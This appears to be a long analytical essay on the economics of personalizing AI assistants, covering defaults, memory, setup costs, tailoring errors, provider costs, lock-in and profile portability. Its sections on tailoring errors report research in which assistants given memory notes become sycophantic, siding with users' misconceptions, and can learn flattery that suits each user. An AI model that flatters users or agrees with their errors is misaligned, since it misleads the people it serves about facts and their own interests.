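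Carroll and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which people give too much weight to the present. Suppose that writing instructions takes ten minutes and saves one minute a week. Waiting a week brings the total to eleven minutes, because the user loses one minute of savings. A user who gives future time half the weight of present time treats those eleven minutes as 5.5, which seems better than spending ten minutes today. Waiting will seem better again next week, so a user who always expects to do it the following week can keep postponing it indefinitely.

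As in the model by Castro and colleagues, the loss from a poor default grows with the square of its distance from what the person wants. People near the default lose little by delaying, and people far from it act at once. If people procrastinate enough, those in between can lose the most overall, because the default is bad enough that they lose something every week but not bad enough to make them act.

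Which policy is best depends on how much people differ and how much they procrastinate:

- A default in the middle works best when people want similar things and don't procrastinate much.
- Requiring a choice works best when people differ a lot and tend to procrastinate.
- When people differ a lot but procrastinate only a little, the best default may be off to one side. People at the other end are then far enough from it to switch immediately.

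The researchers add that defaults have an advantage when the planner knows more than people do about what is good for them. Most users of an assistant know whether they like emoji, but many couldn't say which model or how much reasoning would suit their requests.

A provider can use the Arena estimates by Fradkin and colleagues to calculate roughly which questions its assistant should ask. Suppose the provider learns exactly how each user feels about one feature and includes it only for those who like it. Compared with the best single policy for everyone, the average gain is 0.57 logits for links, 0.35 for emoji and 0.24 for tables, but only 0.01 for making answers one standard deviation longer. These gains apply only if the feature is a sensible option for the answer and users' tastes last. Asking about length adds almost nothing because nearly all Arena voters prefer longer answers, which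 a default can provide.

In *Deciding by Default* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. Defaults save people from deciding everything, but a single default creates errors when people's situations differ. The blog Reading the Markets (2015) quotes Sunstein's conditions that favour asking people to choose, which include a familiar subject, people who want to choose, and value in learning from the choice.

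Sunstein's third option is a personalized default, which applies automatically but differs from person to person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, such a default can use people's past choices to offer some of the benefits of active choosing without the effort. An assistant's memory does roughly this. A simpler version is a retirement fund that adjusts its investments to a worker's expected retirement date. Carroll and colleagues caution that tailoring defaults to visible characteristics such as age may help only a little, because much of the variation in workers' needs is invisible to the employer.

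### How many people customize their assistant?

No company seems to have published the share of its users who write standing instructions. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) points out that little is known about why people customize an assistant or how doing so affects their view of the AI. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. Users who write instructions may therefore report being more satisfied even if the answers are no better.

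How often people tell an assistant to remember something is indirect evidence of whether they find stating preferences worth the effort. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines the complete ChatGPT histories, up to February 2026, donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, only 4.64%, or about 330, followed a direct command such as "remember this". The histories contain almost 1.1 million prompts, so users gave about one such command per 3,300 prompts. The true rate is somewhat higher, since some prompts predate the memory feature and the keyword search may have missed unusual wording, but these users still rarely told ChatGPT what to remember.

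Some people don't know about the options. All 20 participants in the website study had used ChatGPT for at least a year, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of memory. Six had no saved memories, either because they had turned the feature off or because ChatGPT had never created any.

### The cost in privacy

Automatic memory removes most of the effort of stating preferences, but users then reveal things without deciding to. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to classify the donated conversations. It found personal health information in 21% of them and rated 3.6% as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a stigmatized condition with details that could identify the person. These percentages depend on the model's judgment, and people with the most sensitive conversations may have declined to donate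 their whole history.

Memory can increase the exposure by keeping a fact after its context is gone. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting diagnostic label. A user who asks about one bad week of sleep may not expect an assistant to treat it as a permanent condition.

When Entezami and Endres asked participants to look through the memories ChatGPT had saved about them, most found the memories accurate. Participants were more bothered by privacy than by errors. One was alarmed to find their date of birth and planned to delete it. Several liked having ChatGPT remember the details of a software project but didn't want it to carry personal information into unrelated conversations. Others were happy to share anything that made the answers better.

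Users give up much less privacy by stating a preference about style, such as "short answers, no tables", than by disclosing a personal circumstance, such as a health condition.

### Break-even in minutes

The trial at Google DeepMind provides the clearest measurement of what a detailed profile costs. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants took a median of 26 minutes to complete a long questionnaire, which did not detectably make the chatbot more useful. At the $20 an hour participants were paid, that time cost $8.67. A commercial product could use a shorter questionnaire, because this one included psychological scales and also screened participants.

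To compare methods, assume that a user sends 25 messages a week. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives figures for mid-2025 of about 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly users, which works out to about that number. There are two estimates of the benefit:

- **Low: 18 seconds a week.** In PRISM-X, people's hypothetical payments valued the personal vector at ten cents a week more than pooled tuning. At $20 an hour, ten cents buys 18 seconds. The difference is small enough that chance could explain it.
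- **Higher: one minute a week.** This assumes that about six of the 25 answers each save the user ten seconds of reading or retyping.

The 26 minutes for the questionnaire was measured. The other times in the table are assumptions based on a user reading 240 words a minute, typing 200 characters a minute, and comparing two answers of 120 words each.

| Method | Time needed | Weeks to recover it, low benefit | Weeks to recover it, higher benefit |
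| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five questions, 15 seconds each | 1.25 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| A short standing instruction | 2 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| A standing instruction of 1,500 characters | 10 minutes | 33 | 10 |
| 15 comparisons | 15 minutes | 50 | 15 |
| DeepMind's questionnaire | 26 minutes | 87 | 26 |
| 40 comparisons | 40 minutes | 133 | 40 |

Under either estimate, the benefit of stating clear preferences soon outweighs the couple of minutes it takes. The longer methods are harder to justify, even though they should produce larger benefits than the table assumes. Making 40 comparisons instead of 15 is worthwhile only if the extra benefit makes up for another 25 minutes of effort. In the steering simulation, later choices added much less than early ones.

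The low estimate is an average over everyone in PRISM-X, including people whom the default already suited. If only 39% of users had tastes unusual enough to benefit, as in the example with λ = 1, the same average would mean a benefit of about 47 seconds a week for each of them. It would take these users 13 weeks instead of 33 to recover the ten minutes spent on an instruction. It makes sense for an assistant to offer customization to everyone but require answers to only one or two quick questions.

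Many people also use an assistant too little for a long setup to save them time overall. The median person in Zaman and Hoque's data had sent 427 prompts in total. Across those prompts, personalization would have saved about five minutes at the low estimate and about 17 minutes at the higher one, both less than the 26 minutes the questionnaire takes.

Clarifying questions are worthwhile only if the assistant asks them selectively. One 15-second question before every answer would take more than six minutes a week, far more than either estimate of the benefit. If a poor answer takes the user a minute to read and correct, and the question would prevent it, asking saves time on average when the chance of a poor answer is above 25%.

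Memory requires no setup and saves time mainly by sparing users from repeating themselves. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the feature, especially for long projects, but doesn't say how much time it saves. In the diary study by Sumida and colleagues, users raised the past or reacted to being remembered in about 0.75% of their messages. At 25 messages a week, that is about ten times a year. If memory saves 30 seconds each time, it saves five minutes a year, less than the twelve minutes a user would spend checking the stored memories for a minute each month. But someone who starts three chats a week about the same project, and would otherwise spend a minute on background in each, saves about two and a half hours a year.

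## When does tailoring make answers worse?

Learning about a user can make an assistant's answers worse, even if it takes none of the user's time. When ChatGPT users compared answers written with and without memories about them, answers from models told to use memories whenever possible won only 43% of the comparisons. Several studies have looked for specific faults that could produce a result like this.

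### Using a fact where it doesn't belong

A user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The stored preference is accurate and concerns music, so the memory system retrieves it and the assistant recommends fast tracks. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce RPEval, which tests whether a model can identify when a stored preference applies.

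Each test item pairs a short request with a preference. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, mix suggestions based on it with general ones, or base the whole answer on it. GPT-4.1 generated the items, and people checked the 953 in the final test. In a harder version, each item has three to eight irrelevant preferences, and the model is correct only if it ignores all of them. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

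| | Should ignore the preference | Should mix it with general suggestions | Should base the answer on it | Should ignore three to eight preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 12% |

When they should have ignored a preference, three of the four models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three options. Their instructions had told them to judge whether the preference applied. The smallest model had the lowest score, which casts doubt on Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The test can't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers generated the irrelevant preferences to go with particular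 requests.

Their proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from the wording of the request:

1. It lists the ways the user might want the preferences used.
2. For each one, a language model imagines how the user would have phrased the request. The closer this is to the real request, the higher that intention ranks. Someone who wanted drumming to fall asleep to would probably have said so.
3. It separately ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the stored preferences alone.
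4. It adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the best total.

This is a rough version of Bayes' rule, in which the probability of an intention is proportional to P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory).

RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24% of requests with several stored preferences, compared with 7% for the best simple prompt. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of the failures they collected from a large commercial assistant. But they chose those cases because the assistant had failed, so a different system would get some of them right anyway. A plain prompt handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner. Adding a reminder to consider relevance lowered the plain prompt's figure to 13%, so a simple instruction is not a reliable fix.

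### Turning one clue into a trait

An assistant might conclude from one request to translate a French letter that the user is learning French, and later suggest French films, when the user only wanted to read the letter. If the assistant records this guess in memory as fact, it gives one observation too much weight instead of shrinking its estimate toward the population average.

Entezami and Endres had 14 people look through their saved ChatGPT memories, and several found entries that were out of date or came from one-off conversations they considered unimportant. One participant said it would be really annoying if an assistant kept bringing up a specific thing they had once asked about.

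A name and an age are also weak evidence about a person, but language models can draw strong conclusions from them. In a separate experiment, Entezami and Endres had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites for 20 invented people. Half were online shops, and half were personal sites to showcase the person's hobbies and skills. The prompts differed only in the name and age and mentioned no hobbies, so the models made some up.

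The researchers examined 120 of the personal sites by hand, 30 for each combination of age group and gender. Woodworking appeared as a skill on 25 of the 30 sites for older men and on none of the other 90. Knitting or crochet appeared on 20 of the sites for older women and on no others. Web development appeared on 23 of the sites for young men but only 5 of those for young women.

Woodworking may well be more common among older men, but far fewer than 83% of them do it. A model that always picks the most likely hobby for a group turns a modest difference between groups into an almost total one. A better default would be to leave a placeholder or ask the user.

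The code differed too. GPT-4.1 wrote 23% fewer lines of styling code for older people's personal sites, and DeepSeek's shops averaged 5.5 files for men and 4.3 for women. Nobody rated the websites, so the experiment doesn't show whether these differences made them worse. But users may not notice them. Of 20 people who built a site with their own ChatGPT accounts, 13 said it had personalized the result, and all of their examples concerned the text. A user can easily delete woodworking from a list of hobbies, but is unlikely to correct a code difference they don't know about.

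### Remembering a mistake and losing the correction

Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. The memory system saves only the user's belief. Months later the user asks how to treat a cold, and the assistant recommends antibiotics based on that memory. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested for this in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), using 398 questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model played a user who expressed a misconception in a short conversation with an assistant. The model under test then received either the whole conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had taken from it, and answered the question.

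The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. A switch means the model answered correctly without any context but changed to the answer the misconception favoured.

| What the model received | Switches, science and medicine | Switches, moral dilemmas | Accuracy, moral dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 90% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 79% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62% |
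| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 56% |

The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

The small increase on science and medicine is clearer evidence of error than the results on the dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a collection in which most people agree on the right action, but when a model is given a note about the user's moral views, it might be reasonable to treat those views as the standard the user wants applied. The rates are also much higher than they would be in everyday use, because every question concerned the misconception and Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per dilemma, so the misconception was almost all the information the model had about the user.

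Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to how the systems record conversations. Mem0 mainly records what the user says, so on the dilemmas the switch rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the misconception (44%) or criticized it (42%). The rate fell to 7% when the user admitted the mistake. Presentation also matters, since models that received the whole conversation labelled as memories switched 21% of the time, compared with 13% when the same text came with a minimal prompt.

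The researchers tried three changes to Mem0, which initially had a sycophancy rate of 41% on the dilemmas. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 27%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the note-taking reduced it to 20%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced it to 13%. The last two changes also slightly improved accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. An assistant can therefore have memory without this much sycophancy, although the summaries have no way to resolve contradictions that build up over many conversations.

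Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. Over two weeks, 38 students sent a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An AI judge checked whether each reply attributed any fault to the person asking.

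Adding a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no detectable difference for GPT-5.1. Some of the increase does not depend on the particular user, since Gemini's rate rose by 9% even after an invented conversation.

### Liking an answer and being well served by it

After a quarrel, someone may prefer to hear that they did nothing wrong, even though an answer that points out their share of the blame would help them more. Ratings collected on the spot favour the reassuring answer. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made a model more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. This happened with both pooled and personal ratings, so a population default can have the same fault. A system that adapts to each person's reactions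 could go further and learn which kind of flattery works on that person.

A writing experiment shows how measuring immediate approval can mislead. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two opposing articles and write an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The suggestions drew only on passages the participant had highlighted while reading for 24 people, and on the full articles for the other 22.

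| | Suggestions from the writer's highlights | Suggestions from the full articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested passages accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Share of the essay that was unedited AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Edits per writer | 588 | 1,847 |
| Sense of autonomy (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen writer with ordinary suggestions would report more autonomy than a randomly chosen writer with personalized ones about 72% of the time. The figure for ownership is nearly the same. For satisfaction it is 60%, which could be due to chance in a study of this size. A provider that tracked only the acceptance rate would still consider the personalized version a success.

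The result may reflect this study's design more than personalization in general. Writers in the personalized group knew that the AI would see only their highlights, and they highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. Qin and colleagues suggest that these writers highlighted to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles. An assistant that had already learned a writer's style would not require this highlighting and might affect the writer's sense of ownership differently.

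### What if the assistant read the user perfectly?

Most of these faults come from misreading the user. An assistant that understood a request perfectly would not recommend fast music for sleep or infer a hobby from one translation request. It would also know that someone who asks about treating a cold wants to get better, whatever they believe about antibiotics.

Flattery is different because an assistant could predict exactly which answer the user would pick now and still flatter them. To prevent flattery, it would have to know which answer the user would endorse after thinking it over and seeing the consequences. Votes and ratings mostly show which answer users pick in the moment.

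Understanding users better can make some problems worse. Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Personal context made the explanations more one-sided in the student's favour, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. A model that inferred everyone's politics correctly would presumably slant its explanations for more people. Some users might be happy with that, but a society has less common ground for argument when everyone hears their own side.

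Gârbacea raises a related concern about lock-in. People develop new tastes and values partly by coming across things they did not ask for. A provider has a reason to try alternatives only while it is unsure what a user likes, so one that knows the user's current tastes exactly may never show them the unfamiliar style or argument that would have changed their mind. This is plausible, but measuring it would take a study lasting years.

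### What should stay the same for everyone?

Gârbacea nevertheless argues that models should learn individual preferences, because answers fitted to the average preference can suit nobody well, and people with minority tastes lose the most. One objection is that an assistant is harder to hold accountable if everyone gets a different version, because regulators and researchers can't easily check what it does. Gârbacea replies that personalization can vary style and emphasis while keeping accuracy and safety constant.

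The reply addresses the worry about standards better than the worry about checking them. GPT-5.2 answered 95% of the moral dilemmas correctly without context and 56% with Mem0's notes, so an auditor who tested only the default would miss the problem. Bounds are useful only if someone tests the assistant with realistic memories and profiles.

Another objection is that a detailed profile makes manipulation easier, since a system can learn which arguments and emotional appeals work on a particular person. Gârbacea replies that a single default also manipulates people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Both kinds of influence are real, but they call for different protection because a tailored appeal may be visible only to its target, which makes it harder for critics to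 examine than a default that everyone sees. Gârbacea's proposed safeguards, including independent audits and profiles that users can inspect and delete, address this risk more directly than the comparison with defaults does.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which predates today's memory features, set out a taxonomy of the benefits and risks of personalized language models and a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. In a tiered system, the law could set the outer limits, providers could add their own, and users could choose freely within those limits.

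Gârbacea sorts behaviour by where its effects fall:

- **Free to vary:** tone, length, format and level of expertise, which mainly affect the user.
- **Variable with safeguards:** value-laden or emotionally charged topics, and anything involving vulnerable people.
- **The same for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties.

Accuracy doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because a wrong answer about how long to boil an egg affects only the person who asked. A stronger reason for treating accuracy differently is that users can tell whether an answer is short or friendly, but often can't tell whether it is true.

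Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users put no weight on accuracy. Suppose one of these users has a taste for links one standard deviation above average, which makes a link worth 1.44 logits to them. They are choosing between two answers that are otherwise equal, but one has a link and scores 3 out of 10 for accuracy, while the other has no link and scores 10. The model predicts that they would pick the inaccurate answer 81% of the time.

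A system that maximized predicted satisfaction would still serve this user the inaccurate answer if it gave everyone the average weight on accuracy. At that weight, the error lowers predicted satisfaction by 1.3 logits, slightly less than the link raises it for this user. Keeping accuracy the same for everyone requires a floor, such as choosing the answer the user would like best among those at least as accurate as the default.

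An accuracy floor would take little away from users if the provider can adjust style separately. Gemini followed style instructions with little loss of accuracy, so an assistant could usually keep the accurate answer and include a reliable link in it. With a router that can only choose among finished answers, users would sometimes lose the style they prefer.

There is also little reason to treat a zero weight as a deliberate preference for errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated 29,347 responses. Factuality was among their highest stated priorities, but their ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures meant to capture the qualities they had been asked about.

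Participants who said a quality mattered more to them still tended to favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. This fits the earlier explanation that some Arena voters missed the errors. Giving those voters less accurate answers would take advantage of errors they hadn't noticed.

Some people have good reasons not to care about accuracy, such as when they want a tall tale or a list of wild ideas. An assistant with good defaults can usually infer this from the request. Users can also reasonably differ in how long they will wait for fact-checking, as long as quick answers identify what hasn't been checked.

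## What does personalization cost providers, and who keeps the benefit?

Personalization takes computing power as well as users' time. As Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), an assistant with memory rereads its notes about the user when it handles later requests. The provider pays for that computation each time.

### Cost per user per month

Providers measure usage in tokens, chunks of text that average about four characters in English. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), businesses pay less for input tokens than for output tokens, because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time. Text that the provider has recently processed and cached is cheaper still.

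Prices differ widely between models, so the table uses assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The user sends 25 messages a week, or about 108 a month. Each request has 1,000 tokens of input, and each answer has 800 tokens, the Arena average. Without personalization, serving this user costs 54 cents a month.

| Method | Added to each request | Extra cost per month |
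| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned personal vector, as in PRISM-X | Equivalent of 10 input tokens | $0.001 |
| A few style instructions | 50 input tokens | $0.005 |
| Standing instruction of 1,500 characters | 375 input tokens | $0.04 |
| Memory notes | 2,000 input tokens | $0.22 |
| A long record of past messages | 20,000 input tokens | $2.16 |
| Choosing between two responses | 1 more response | $0.54 |
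| Choosing among ten responses | 9 more responses | $4.86 |

All of these figures are proportional to the assumed prices. A provider's own costs are lower than its list prices, which include a profit. Maintaining memory also costs money. If a background process rereads each month's chats once, that adds about 11 cents, for a total of 33 cents.

Spending more on personalization doesn't always improve it. Fradkin and colleagues predicted that steering a model with a few style instructions would achieve a slightly higher win rate than choosing among ten models' responses, at about a nine-hundredth of the cost. Longer memory can also be poor value, since the diary users in MemUse were no more satisfied when the chatbot read 22 times as much text.

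Personalization can save money. Reading 2,000 tokens of notes costs as much as writing 400 tokens, so memory notes pay for themselves if they lead the assistant to shorten its answers from 800 tokens to 400.

A provider could also train a small set of extra weights for each user and load them alongside the shared model. Ten million weights take up about 20 megabytes, which would cost 0.04 cents a month to store at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte. Training for one pass on 40 comparisons, or about 64,000 tokens of responses, would cost 64 cents at $10 per million tokens.

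The cost of running personal weights is less clear. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) shouldn't raise the cost per token, because the model stays the same size. But chips work most efficiently when they process many people's requests with the same weights, which personal weights make harder. In January 2025, OpenAI charged businesses more per token for fine-tuned models than for the originals, perhaps because they cost more to run or because customers were willing to pay more. The provider also has to retrain personal weights whenever it replaces the shared model, whereas a new model can read the old notes.

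Users bear most of the cost of teaching an assistant. Collecting 40 comparisons costs the provider about 20 cents in extra responses and takes the user 40 minutes, worth about $13 at $20 an hour.

### Fixed and recurring costs

If a provider with 100 million users spends $20 million on a better default, it pays 20 cents per user, once. Memory at 33 cents per user per month costs $3.96 per user in the first year, or almost $400 million in total. Over that year, memory would cost less than the better default only for a provider with fewer than about five million users.

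Large providers should therefore fix their defaults first, even though outputs grow more alike as more people accept the same default. Memory has development costs too, and a better default can cost more to run. If it makes every answer 160 tokens longer, it adds about 9 cents per user each month.

Caching also saves providers more on the default than on personalization. All users can share one cached copy of the provider's general instructions, but one person's notes are useful only for that person. The provider may have to process those notes again if the user comes back after a few days.

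Falling prices will reduce these costs, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of a model as good as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers pay per token has barely changed because they keep moving to better models. If a provider always uses a recent model to read memory, memory will remain roughly the same share of its costs.

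### Pricing customization

Bergemann and colleagues model a single seller whose customers can buy input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning. A customer's benefit is

θ × x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ

where x, y and z are the amounts of input, output and fine-tuning, and b is the quality of the model without fine-tuning. The exponents determine how quickly the returns to each diminish. The number θ summarizes how much the customer's tasks are worth and how many there are. The seller doesn't know any customer's θ, so it offers a menu of packages and lets customers choose.

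In the paper's worked example, θ runs from 0 to 1. If the seller charged exactly what each token cost, the 25% of potential customers with θ above 1/2 would buy fine-tuning. The most profitable menu sells it only to the 11% above 2/3, and prices out the 56% below 1/3.

The seller withholds fine-tuning from the middle group to protect its income from the top group. If a cheap package included some fine-tuning, the customers who value it most would buy that package instead of the expensive one. In this example, the seller keeps 60% of the total surplus (value minus cost, summed over all customers) and customers keep 40%. The split depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that a profit-maximizing seller may not offer customization to many people who value it at more than it costs to provide.

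Competition limits what a seller can keep. In the 2026 revision of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann and colleagues add cheaper open-source rivals to the analysis and find that these rivals change both how many people buy and how much each person buys.

Demirer and colleagues' data show how much room sellers have to charge more than their rivals. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they handle less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for business access to models. Customers evidently pay for qualities that the benchmarks miss. No single model leads in every use, and customers often favour different models for different kinds of work even when the models' scores are similar.

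Such differences make it worthwhile to choose among models, but few firms do so regularly. By mid-2025, about half of the firms in the data used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those still put over 90% of their usage on one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These are businesses choosing models for tasks, so the figures are only indirect evidence about individual tastes. Caoui finds that consumers' tastes differ mainly over style, where models differ systematically. A provider with only one model can copy much of a rival's style through steering, which gives users with unusual tastes less reason to leave.

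### Subscriptions and advertising

Providers usually charge a flat monthly fee or nothing for consumer assistants, so memory brings in no extra revenue directly. They still offer it for free. In March 2026, Google made Personal Intelligence, which draws on Gmail and Photos, free for all American users, according to *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

Memory can pay for itself in one way by keeping subscribers longer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $10 to serve and has a 5% chance of cancelling each month. The provider expects to earn $10 a month for 20 months, or $200. Adding memory at 33 cents a month reduces the monthly margin to $9.67, so the provider breaks even if the chance of cancelling falls to 4.84%. That is one fewer cancellation a month for every 600 subscribers. The provider earns the same whether those subscribers stay because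 the answers are better or because leaving has become harder.

A flat fee also gives the provider a reason to limit use. Every extra message costs the provider money but adds no revenue, so it profits from short answers and cheaper models as long as people don't cancel.

Advertising can reward a provider whose assistant takes more messages to solve a problem. Suppose each message brings in 1 cent from advertisers and costs half a cent to answer. The provider earns half a cent if the assistant solves a problem in one message, and 1.5 cents if it takes three. Under a subscription, the three messages would only add to the provider's costs, at 1.5 cents instead of half a cent. With advertising, the one-message assistant earns more only if users come back with more than three times as many problems, or if it keeps enough of them from leaving.

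Personalization sharpens this conflict because the assistant can learn what keeps each person talking, which might be a follow-up question for one user and praise for another. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop co-organized by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), warns that systems judged on engagement learn what reliably produces reactions, which may not help people make lasting progress. A provider can resist this incentive, as OpenAI has promised to do.

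A provider's default can also serve the provider's own interests when users don't want to bother changing it. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. Users can accept the default, choose their own amount or leave. If choosing takes no effort, users who stay get the amount that suits them best. The default affects the outcome only when users value not having to choose, and the provider can then set it with revenue in mind.

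### The cost of leaving

A profile built over a year can give many people good reason to stay with an assistant even after a better one appears. Suppose the profile saves the user one minute a week. A rival's better model would save another 30 seconds a week if it had the same profile. Rebuilding the profile would take 25 minutes, and the user would need 50 weeks to recover that time. Switching without rebuilding it would leave the user 30 seconds a week worse off.

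If the two models are equally good, the switching cost is either the value of the time needed to rebuild the profile or the total value the user would lose by going without it, whichever is smaller. The table assumes that time is worth $20 an hour and that the user looks one year ahead.

| Weekly benefit of the profile | Cost of rebuilding it | Cost of doing without it for a year | Switching cost |
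| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 25 minutes | 52 minutes | 25 minutes ($8.33) |
| 18 seconds | 25 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes ($5.20) |

The weekly benefit is 70% smaller in the second row, but the switching cost is only 38% smaller. The incumbent could charge up to $5.20 more than its rival over the year without losing this user, which exceeds the $3.96 it spends on a year of memory. Memory that improves answers only slightly can therefore justify the investment because it locks the user in. If the profile had no value, a well-informed user would lose nothing by leaving it behind.

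Users may also overestimate what they would lose. In *Make the switch* (2026), Sanglaji, a product manager at Google, writes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) suggests that leaving an assistant is psychologically hard for people who have told it about their relationships and how they cope. It proposes, but does not test, that this difficulty will concentrate the market in a few firms.

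*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists memory as one source of lock-in, alongside technical settings and connections to other software, and argues that a large enough difference in price or performance can overcome all of them. Turnover has been quick among the models businesses use. Demirer and colleagues find that the leading model on OpenRouter typically stays in the lead for only a few months.

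Lock-in should be weakest for preferences about style, because a user can often state them to a new assistant in seconds. Repeating the details of a long project or a family's circumstances takes much longer. Style is also where personalization is predicted to bring the largest gains, so the largest gains are the easiest for users to take to another provider.

### Moving a profile to a rival

In 2026, Google and Anthropic both offered tools for bringing memories from other assistants. They work by asking the old assistant what it knows:

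1. The user copies a prompt from the new assistant and pastes it into the old one. Anthropic's version asks for every stored memory, including instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and past corrections.
2. The old assistant writes out a list.
3. The user pastes the list into the new assistant, which saves what it considers important.

The old provider doesn't have to cooperate, because its assistant is only answering a question. If the process takes three minutes and carries over 80% of the profile in the example above, the user has five minutes of explaining left. Switching then takes eight minutes instead of 25, and the user makes up that time in 16 weeks.

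Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that imports are experimental and that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Users can also ask Claude to write out its memories for use elsewhere. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says users can also upload their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, at up to 5 gigabytes per file, then search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini. Google may use imported chats to train its models.

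Neither tool transfers everything. The old assistant writes the list and can leave things out. The user has to reconnect email and other apps. Any numerical estimate of the user's tastes stays with the old provider, and so would personal weights, which work only with the model they were trained for. Notes in plain language are the easiest kind of personalization to move.

When a user's profile moves to a new assistant, its mistakes move too. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that a system, not a person, put together the profile shown in Google's demonstration, using passing remarks from months of chats. If the old assistant wrongly concluded that someone was learning French, the new one may receive this as a plain fact, without the conversation it came from.

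The Stanford proposal would replace one-time copying with a user-owned data store that many assistants can use. Each entry would include its source, date and confidence, and the store would keep what the user said separate from what a model inferred. When an assistant requests information, a permission service would check what it may access, a router would select the part relevant to the task, and a log would record the access.

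In the report's example, a student called Alice moves from one maths app to another. She lets the new app see only her maths skills and how she likes to learn. The new app then records her progress in her own profile, which stays up to date wherever she studies. Imported notes, by contrast, start to diverge from the original if the user keeps using both assistants.

The proposal deliberately leaves out bulk copies of a profile and depends on shared standards that don't yet exist. Earlier personal data stores attracted few users, partly because people had to host them and keep adding information themselves. Stanford HAI expects language models to reduce that work by letting people state and update preferences in ordinary sentences.

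### Should profiles be portable?

The main argument for portability is that it increases competition. If users can take their profiles to another provider, their current provider has to offer good answers and fair prices to keep them. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites studies of other online platforms in which lower switching costs coincided with more switching and stronger competition, though it notes that some economists doubt this always holds. One reason for doubt is that firms that expect to keep their users may offer generous terms at the start, such as free memory.

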